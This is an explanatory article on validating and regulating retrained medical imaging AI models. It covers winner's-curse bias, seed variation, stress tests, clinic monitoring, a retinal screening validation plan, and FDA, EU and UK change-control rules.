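A developer who has trained ten models may want to install the one with the highest test score. Suppose all ten are equally accurate, but each score includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. A test on about 440 cases would produce roughly this much noise if exactly one of any two models was right on 15% of them. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The selected model's score would therefore overstate its accuracy by about 1.54 × 1.3 = 2.0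 points on average, although the model is no more accurate than the other nine.

If the models' true accuracies differ, choosing the model with the highest score helps. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true accuracies and *σ* the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. On average, the chosen model's true accuracy is 1.54*τ*²/√(*τ*² + *σ*²) above the mean, and its score exceeds its true accuracy by 1.54*σ*²/√(*τ*² + *σ*²). The table gives both figures in percentage points for *σ* = 1.3.

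| True spread between models (*τ*) | Real gain from choosing the best | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 0.4 |

The top row resembles a choice based on the ordinary held-out test, where retrained models are nearly tied. The bottom row is closer to what can happen on a new camera, since agreement with graders varied by about six points across five retrained retinal models on one unseen camera. Graded photographs from the camera the clinic will use can therefore be valuable for choosing a model. Photographs from a different camera may not help, just as scores in the validation hospital did not identify the best tissue-slide models for the test hospital.

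In every row, the winning score overestimates the chosen model's accuracy on average. To estimate that accuracy, the developer needs a new set of patients whose data were not used to choose the model.

### Comparing two training methods

Claims that a new method is better than an old one have a related problem. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou et al., 2025) examined such claims in a representative set of papers and estimated the probability that the method reported as better was no better than its rival. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of papers on classification and 53% of papers on segmentation, which means outlining structures in an image.

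That calculation covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test patients. Sanchez and colleagues added the uncertainty from the seed. If SE is the sampling error of the difference between methods A and B, and *δ* is the standard deviation of each method's score across seeds, the combined error is

SE_total = √(SE² + *δ*_A² + *δ*_B²)

If the measured difference between two methods has a sampling error of 0.5 points, and each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the total standard error of the difference is √(0.25 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 points. To keep the probability of falsely claiming that the new method is better below 5%, it must lead by about 1.64 times this error, or 2.5 points. Without seed variation, the required lead would be 0.8 points.

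Testing on more patients reduces only the first term. With unlimited patients, the error would still be √2, or 1.4 points, and a one-point lead would have about a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction. Training more models reduces the other two terms. If the researchers average the scores of ten seeds for each method, the combined error falls to √(0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.67 points, and a lead of 1.1 points is enough.

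The extra terms apply when comparing training pipelines. When a hospital chooses between two frozen models, the effect of each seed is a fixed part of the model. The hospital therefore needs to account only for sampling error, and it could reasonably prefer a model that leads by one point even if that model's training method is no better on average.

The one-point seed variation is also uncertain. Sanchez and colleagues based it on earlier studies, all with fewer than 200 test cases, in which the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. With so few cases, part of that variation is probably sampling noise. Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to shrink with larger test sets, for which they acknowledge they may have overestimated the risk of false claims, but they suspect that variation within subgroups could remain large.

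### The best model or the average

Averaging the models instead of choosing one usually improves accuracy on ordinary held-out cases, but it may not be the best option under a distribution shift. The table gives accuracy and its standard deviation across models, both in per cent, for two sets of retrained networks in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues. BiT is a larger network than ResNet-50 and was pretrained on far more photographs.

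| Test photographs | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |

On pixelated photographs, even an ensemble averaging all 50 ResNet-50 models did not beat the best single model. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of 50 would typically score about 25%, five points above the mean. Averaging can't correct a weakness that most of the models share. On tests where the models varied less, a smaller ensemble beat the best single model.

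The comparison favours the single model, because D'Amour and colleagues identified it from its results on the pixelated photographs. A developer without labelled examples of the new condition would be picking a model more or less at random. The model that did best on pixelated photographs also had no clear advantage on the other alterations.

Choosing therefore makes sense when the developer has enough labelled cases from the conditions of use, and averaging is safer when those conditions are unknown. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that a developer could do both by averaging only the models that meet the application's requirements. The resulting ensemble is a single frozen system, so it needs its own test.

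### Stress tests in radiology

*Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Eche, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) proposes that stress tests become as standard in radiology as crash tests are for cars. These tests modify medical images or divide the test set into subgroups. The comparison holds for exact copies of a trained model, which all behave like the one tested. A retrained model may behave differently, so it needs its own stress tests, much as a new car design needs its own crash test.

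Testing a model on modified images can reveal weaknesses that a test on images from an outside source misses. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports on a model that estimates a child's skeletal age from an X-ray. The model was about as accurate on images from an outside source as on those from its own. When researchers changed image properties such as contrast and resolution, it made significantly more errors large enough to alter a diagnosis.

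It can be hard to tell whether such changes resemble any that a hospital will see. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, try to make them more realistic. Their program encodes a real X-ray as numbers intended to capture the patient's anatomy, then rebuilds the image from them as if it had come from a different scanner.

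The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on real X-rays from another's. Performance fell when the test images came from Philips scanners and rose when they came from IDC scanners. Tests on the generated images correctly predicted the direction of both changes. Across 18 classifiers, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.93. The best of the simple alterations, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of 0.30.

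That correlation combines both directions of scanner change. Nine classifiers were tested on the harmful change and nine on the helpful one. A test that predicted only the direction would put 81 of the 153 pairs of classifiers in the right order and order the rest at random, for an expected Kendall's *τ* of 81/153, or 0.53. The method's actual *τ* was 0.49. The scanner experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can predict which change of scanner will do harm, but not that it can identify which retrained model will handle the change best. The method's *τ* was somewhat higher when the patient's sex changed, alone or together with the scanner.

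The image generator also needs training on real images from the new scanner before it can imitate that scanner, although those images don't need diagnoses. In a test on mammograms, it predicted the direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the drop, particularly on one older machine.

Stress tests should also include patients the model was not designed to diagnose. Young and colleagues tested their melanoma classifier on images of two skin conditions absent from its training data. When the main model misclassified these images as melanoma, it was about as confident as it was for real melanomas.

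### What local testing and monitoring can catch

Some problems appear only when a model runs on a hospital's own equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports testing Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting care. This live run revealed a distribution shift, and the system needed a new threshold.

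The share of patients the model flags is the simplest thing for a clinic to monitor, because it doesn't require knowing who has the disease. If the British programme's recall rate rose from 13% to about 39%, the change would be obvious within the first hundred women screened after the upgrade.

This works much less well for missed disease. In a population where 12.3% have the disease, a retinal model with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90.7% flags 18.9% of patients. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would still flag 16.8%, and the clinic would need about 2,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A small drop in the number of diseased patients attending would have the same effect on the flag rate.

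To catch missed cases, the clinic has to re-examine some of the patients whom the model cleared. Among 1,000 of them, a specialist would expect to find about 20 with the disease if the sensitivity were still 87%, and about 44 if it had fallen to 70%. Cancer screening takes longer to check, because a missed tumour may not be detected for years. The study of Google's system followed women for 39 months.

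The unused retrained models can help here by processing the same images in the background. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in less usual settings. A similar rise in disagreement in a clinic would be a warning, before anyone knew the diagnoses, that its images had changed. The absence of a rise would be less informative, since retrained models often make the same mistakes.

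### A validation plan for one retinal model

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that refers patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy. The training photographs came from a desktop camera, but clinics will also use the model with a new handheld camera. The developer expects a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90.7%, and 12.3% of patients have the disease.

1. **Set the pass mark.** On each camera, the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 80%, and that for specificity above 85%. The developer also decides in advance how to count patients whose photographs are too poor to analyse. In the IDx-DR trial, ten such patients had the disease. Counting them as missed would give a sensitivity of 173/208, or 83%, while counting them as referred would give 183/208, or 88%.

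2. **Retrain before the trial.** The developer builds a retrained set of ten models and compares their accuracy, calibration and decision flips on stored photographs from other cameras, on poor-quality photographs and within age groups. If the models differ by more than chance in patients over 65, for example, the trial should recruit enough of these patients for a separate estimate.

3. **Choose and freeze.** The developer collects about 440 graded photographs from the handheld camera. If the ten models clearly differ on them, it picks the best one or averages the best few. Otherwise it averages all ten. It sets a threshold for each camera, and from then on changes neither the thresholds, the weights nor the image processing.

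4. **Test on new patients.** Staff at ordinary clinics photograph every participant with both cameras, so each diseased participant counts towards both estimates. With 174 diseased participants, a model whose true sensitivity is 87% would pass the 80% mark on a given camera only about three times in four. With 265, it would pass about nine times in ten. Finding 265 takes about 2,150 participants with usable results, or 2,340 recruits if 8% drop out or can't be analysed, as in the IDx-DR trial. About 80 of the 265 might be over 65, which would give a margin of seven points for that group. A margin of five points would require 174.

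5. **Score the unused models.** The developer runs each of the ten original models on the stored trial photographs, which requires no more patients. These results don't affect whether the chosen system passes. If several of the ten fail on the handheld camera, the developer knows that the next version could easily fail too. It should not switch to whichever model happened to score highest, because that score would be inflated.

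6. **Check each clinic.** For the first 200 patients, the clinic runs the system without relying on it. The system should flag about 19% of them, and a share outside the range of 13% to 24% calls for an investigation, though the cause may only be a different mix of patients. Specialists then regularly re-examine a random sample of cleared patients to look for missed disease.

7. **Repeat after changes.** When the camera's software changes, the clinic repeats the 200-patient check. When the developer changes the weights, the new version needs its own trial. The stored photographs can quickly show whether it is much worse than the old one, but once the developer has used them to choose between versions, only new patients can provide an unbiased estimate.

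## Certifying a model and its retrained versions

Retraining an authorised model produces a new model that no trial has tested. Regulators deal with this through change control, the rules on which changes a manufacturer can make to a device without applying for authorisation again. With most devices, an engineer can predict what a change is likely to affect, but retraining with a new seed can change a model's behaviour in ways that its developer did not choose and may not notice.

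### What the FDA authorises

The FDA authorises a particular version of a device for a stated use. Most devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). De Novo requests are for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. The manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

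A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: a list of the intended changes, an assessment of their benefits and risks, and a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the summary of that edition (FDA, 2025) lists the same three parts. A manufacturer with an authorised plan does not need a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

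The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an authorised plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

The FDA therefore authorises a fixed model and, if the manufacturer requests it, a process for replacing that model. A plan that allows retraining covers models that do not yet exist, so the evidence must support claims about both the training pipeline and the current model.

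The 2024 edition lists several changes that could suit a plan. A manufacturer could retrain on new data from the same kind of patients, or add "different makes, models, or versions" of an imaging system. It could also retrain on more data from a particular group of patients and then seek to use the device specifically for that group.

An appendix lists questions for manufacturers, including which "high-risk subpopulations and subgroups (e.g., acquisition protocols)" they need to evaluate and whether the data come from the equipment and settings with which the device will be used. The manufacturer proposes the subgroups and the FDA reviews the proposal, so a subgroup that neither thinks of may go untested.

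The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare a retrained version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each version could be three percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points. If a version fails a preset criterion and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it has to record the failure and keep the version off the market.

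In the appendix, the FDA asks why a manufacturer wants to change a network's layers or training settings, how it will limit overfitting, and how it will allow for disagreement among the clinicians who supply the reference diagnoses. None of the questions concerns the seed, the number of models trained or the variation between training runs. The FDA mentions averaging several models, but only as one possible way to reduce bias. None of its worked examples involves retraining a model on the same data for the same task.

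A second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of an AI device, including the first application. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for patient subgroups and for different data-acquisition equipment. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

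### Cameras named in retinal clearances

The FDA authorises autonomous retinal screening systems for use with specific cameras. The table lists the cameras for EyeArt, IDx-DR and AEYE-DS, which detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor's review.

| System | Year of authorisation | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 2018 | Topcon NW400 |
| EyeArt | 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF |
| EyeArt | 2023 | Topcon NW400 added |
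| AEYE-DS | 2022 | Topcon NW400 |
| AEYE-DS | 2024 | Optomed Aurora, a handheld camera |

The FDA set requirements for retinal diagnostic software when it authorised IDx-DR. The manufacturer must describe how the camera's hardware is expected to affect performance and provide clinical data showing how much the results vary with the camera and the person using it. The manufacturer also needs a protocol that defines how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The requirements do not mention variation between training runs.

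In the 2020 retinal experiment, the models behaved differently on a fifth camera type absent from training. A manufacturer with clearance for only the first four could not market its model for use with the fifth. Naming the cameras in the clearance therefore avoids the problem by excluding unseen cameras from authorised use. A clinic with a different camera has to buy one on the list or wait for the manufacturer to add the clinic's camera.

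Adding a camera requires evidence from that camera. The developers of AEYE-DS, for example, ran two trials with the handheld camera. Their results don't automatically apply to a retrained version of the model. Photographs from the same camera can also differ because of factors such as its software or the operator's skill.

A change control plan could make it quicker to add cameras. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has validated a skin-lesion device with one camera. Its plan sets minimum specifications for smartphone and tablet cameras, and the minimum performance the device must reach on each. The manufacturer can add two smartphones without a new application once it shows that the device performs equivalently on them. It can't add a thermal camera this way, because the plan doesn't cover that technology.

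For an underspecified model, the performance test is a more important safeguard than a list of specifications, because the list covers only the properties that the manufacturer already believes are important. Two cameras can have the same resolution but process colour differently, and one retrained model may be sensitive to that difference while another is not.

### European and British rules

The European Union regulates diagnostic software under the Medical Device Regulation. Most of this software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether devices comply with the law. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the device performs as intended in the patients it is meant for. If the device works with other equipment, such as a camera, the combination has to be safe. The Regulation doesn't specifically require separate results for each camera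 or patient group.

A manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance. New weights would usually count as such a change, whether the retraining used new data or only a new seed. The Regulation also requires "repeatability" from software, but it does not mention training runs. A frozen model can meet this requirement by giving the same result each time it processes the same photograph, even if a retrained copy would give a different one.

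The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical AI that needs a notified body's certificate. These duties don't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the adopted law that postpones them. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing says lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a different part of the Act but left them subject to both the Act and the medical device rules.

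Once the duties apply, the Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to state its performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". Training data will have to reflect the setting where the system will be used, which could include the cameras there, but the Act doesn't require a test for each camera. Systems will also have to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies. A notified body could ask for results from several training runs as evidence of resilience, but the Act doesn't require them.

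The Act has a counterpart to the American plans. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change the provider planned in the initial assessment does not count as substantial. A manufacturer could therefore describe its retraining procedure in advance, though it would still have to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes.

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supports the use of change control plans, but its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* describes them as "not yet formalised" in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for trying out regulatory approaches with companies. According to the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, an earlier pilot found that handling repeated updates was a critical and unresolved problem.

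The 2002 Regulations carry over older European safety and performance requirements and contain no specific rule on subgroup results, image-acquisition equipment or variation between training runs. The general rules for changes to a device determine what a manufacturer has to retest after retraining. The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* presents five principles agreed with the FDA and Health Canada: plans should be focused, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. The principles don't specify a number of training runs or a test for a retrained model.

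The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, has also published a final document on these plans, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which covers the wider life cycle, is still a draft. Manufacturers may eventually be able to use much the same plan in several countries, which would make any gap in the common approach matter more.

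### One retraining under a change control plan

Suppose the FDA has authorised a retinal model for use with a desktop camera and a handheld one, under a plan that allows retraining. The manufacturer's stored test set includes 600 people with disease, 60 of whom were photographed with the handheld camera. The manufacturer retrains the model with a new seed and gets these results.

| Camera | Diseased people | Found by the original | Found by the retrained version |
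|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 540 | 470 (87.0%) | 477 (88.3%) |
| Handheld | 60 | 52 (86.7%) | 45 (75.0%) |
| Both | 600 | 522 (87.0%) | 522 (87.0%) |

On the handheld camera, the new version misses ten people whom the original found and finds three whom the original missed. The acceptance criteria in the plan determine whether the manufacturer can release the new version. The table shows five possibilities. The first row assumes that exactly one version is right on 15% of the diseased cases.

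| Acceptance criterion | Result | Does it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity is less than 5 points below the original's, with 95% confidence | No difference, with a margin of about 3 points | No |
| Overall sensitivity is above 80%, with 95% confidence | Lower limit of 84% | No |
| No statistically significant fall on either camera | *p* = 0.09 on the handheld camera | No |
| At least 80% of diseased people found on each camera | 75% on the handheld camera | Yes |
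| Sensitivity on each camera is less than 5 points below the original's, with 95% confidence | Fall of 11.7 points on the handheld camera | Yes |

The third criterion covers each camera separately, but with only 60 cases it can miss a large fall in performance. The FDA's camera examples use a stricter standard, statistical equivalence, which requires the manufacturer to show that any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance.

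A fixed minimum sensitivity for each camera works fairly well here. With a minimum of 80% and a sample of 60, a new version whose true sensitivity on the handheld camera is 75% has about a 77% chance of falling below the minimum and being stopped. A version whose true sensitivity is still 87% has only about a 4% chance of being stopped by mistake.

The final criterion gives more protection but needs many more patients. With 60 diseased people, a version exactly as good as the original would pass only about one time in six, even if the two disagreed on no more than 15% of cases. The test would need about 470 diseased people photographed with the handheld camera to give such a version an 80% chance of passing. The expense of testing that many people gives manufacturers a reason to propose a weaker criterion, so the FDA's review of the criteria is as important as the test.

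None of these criteria would detect a drop in performance confined to a group that the plan does not name. For example, if the new version did worse only for people over 75, the results for both cameras could look normal.

The manufacturer could also retrain the model with another seed and test it again. Suppose every version has a true sensitivity of 75% on the handheld camera. Each would then have about a 23% chance of meeting the fixed minimum by luck. If the results were independent, at least one of five versions would pass about 73% of the time. The results would not be fully independent, because all five versions would be tested on the same photographs, but repeated attempts would still make the test easier to pass.

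The FDA asks how manufacturers will avoid bias when they use the same test data more than once. It also allows a retest if an investigation shows that the cause of a failure was unrelated to the plan. A plan could close the remaining gap by fixing the number of training runs in advance, requiring the manufacturer to record all of them, and reserving data from previously unused patients to test the final version.

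Even a retrained version that passes every criterion can change some patients' results. The FDA asks whether the manufacturer will run stored patient data through the new version and tell people about clinically meaningful changes. But this question is about communication, and a plan need not limit the number of decision flips.

### Reporting guidelines

Journals and reviewers use separate guidelines to judge whether a study reports its methods properly. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. It recommends that researchers report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and report differences in performance between hospitals or other clusters if they examined them. It includes no recommendation to train the model more than once.

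CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging published in 2020 and updated in 2024, comes closer. Researchers who follow it should describe how they set the starting weights and selected the final model. The 2020 version also called for the number of models trained. A reader could learn from these details that a developer had picked the best of 20 models, but not how much the 20 differed on images from a new camera.

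PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction-model studies, and STARD-AI covers studies of the accuracy of AI diagnostic tests. Neither requires results from several training runs. This is understandable for STARD-AI, since the test under study is usually one particular model. The omission matters more for studies that introduce a new training method, because readers will use the method to train their own models.

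A paper can therefore satisfy these guidelines with a single training run. Its confidence intervals would normally reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. Researchers could go beyond the guidelines, most simply by adding a table of each training run's results for the main subgroups and types of equipment.

### Whether regulators should require several training runs

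The main argument against a requirement is that only the installed model is used on patients, and a trial can test that model directly. A manufacturer that did not plan to retrain its model would have to produce evidence about models it would never sell.

That argument depends on the amount of direct evidence, which is often small for a subgroup. In the handheld-camera example, suppose a pipeline produces either sound models, with 87% sensitivity on that camera, or faulty ones, with 75%. The manufacturer trains one model, and it passes the fixed minimum of 80%. The table shows the probability that the model is faulty anyway.

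| Share of training runs that produce a faulty model | After passing with 60 diseased people | After passing with 470 diseased people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| 50% | About 19% | 0.6% |

How often the pipeline produces a faulty model makes a large difference to how far a regulator should trust a test on 60 cases, but hardly matters with 470, because the larger test almost always catches a faulty model. When the manufacturer can't recruit enough patients from a small group, it can train the model several times to roughly estimate how often the pipeline goes wrong. Testing those models also requires labelled cases, but the manufacturer can use the same stored photographs for every model.

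The case for a requirement is even stronger when a change control plan allows repeated retraining. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and local updates that adapt a device to a particular hospital. If 100 hospitals each received their own retrained model and one training run in ten was faulty, about ten hospitals would get a faulty model. A test on 60 people with the disease at each hospital would miss about two of these faulty models. With results from several training runs, the regulator would know of this risk before authorising the plan.

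Cost is a weak objection for many image models. Training ten models would take about 360 hours on a graphics processor at the speed Bosma and colleagues reported. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $1,100, far less than the cost of a clinical trial. Cost is a stronger objection for foundation models, because a manufacturer could afford to repeat the fine-tuning but perhaps not the pretraining. If it bought the network from another company, it may also lack access to the pretraining data.

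Manufacturers may also want to keep their training methods secret. They could give the results to the regulator in confidence, as they already do with much of an application. The FDA's recommendations for public summaries of change control plans exclude trade secrets. A hospital would then have to rely on the regulator's judgement, but the public summary could still state how many models the manufacturer trained and how much their sensitivity differed on each camera.

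The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a good result. A manufacturer could easily meet a limit on the spread in results between seeds by freezing most of the network and retraining only its last layer, which would make the copies alike without making them safe. In small subgroups, sampling noise could also make equally good models appear to differ, and the limit would then favor manufacturers that leave those groups out of their tests.

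A regulator could avoid this by requiring manufacturers to report the results but setting no maximum spread. The requirement makes most sense for change control plans that allow retraining, and for devices with limited direct evidence on an important camera or patient group. The manufacturer would train perhaps ten models and report each one's sensitivity and specificity on every camera and in every named subgroup, along with the number of cases. The regulator could then ask for data from more patients where the models differed by more than chance would explain. The extra runs would add little for a frozen device with ample evidence for each intended use and no plan for retraining.
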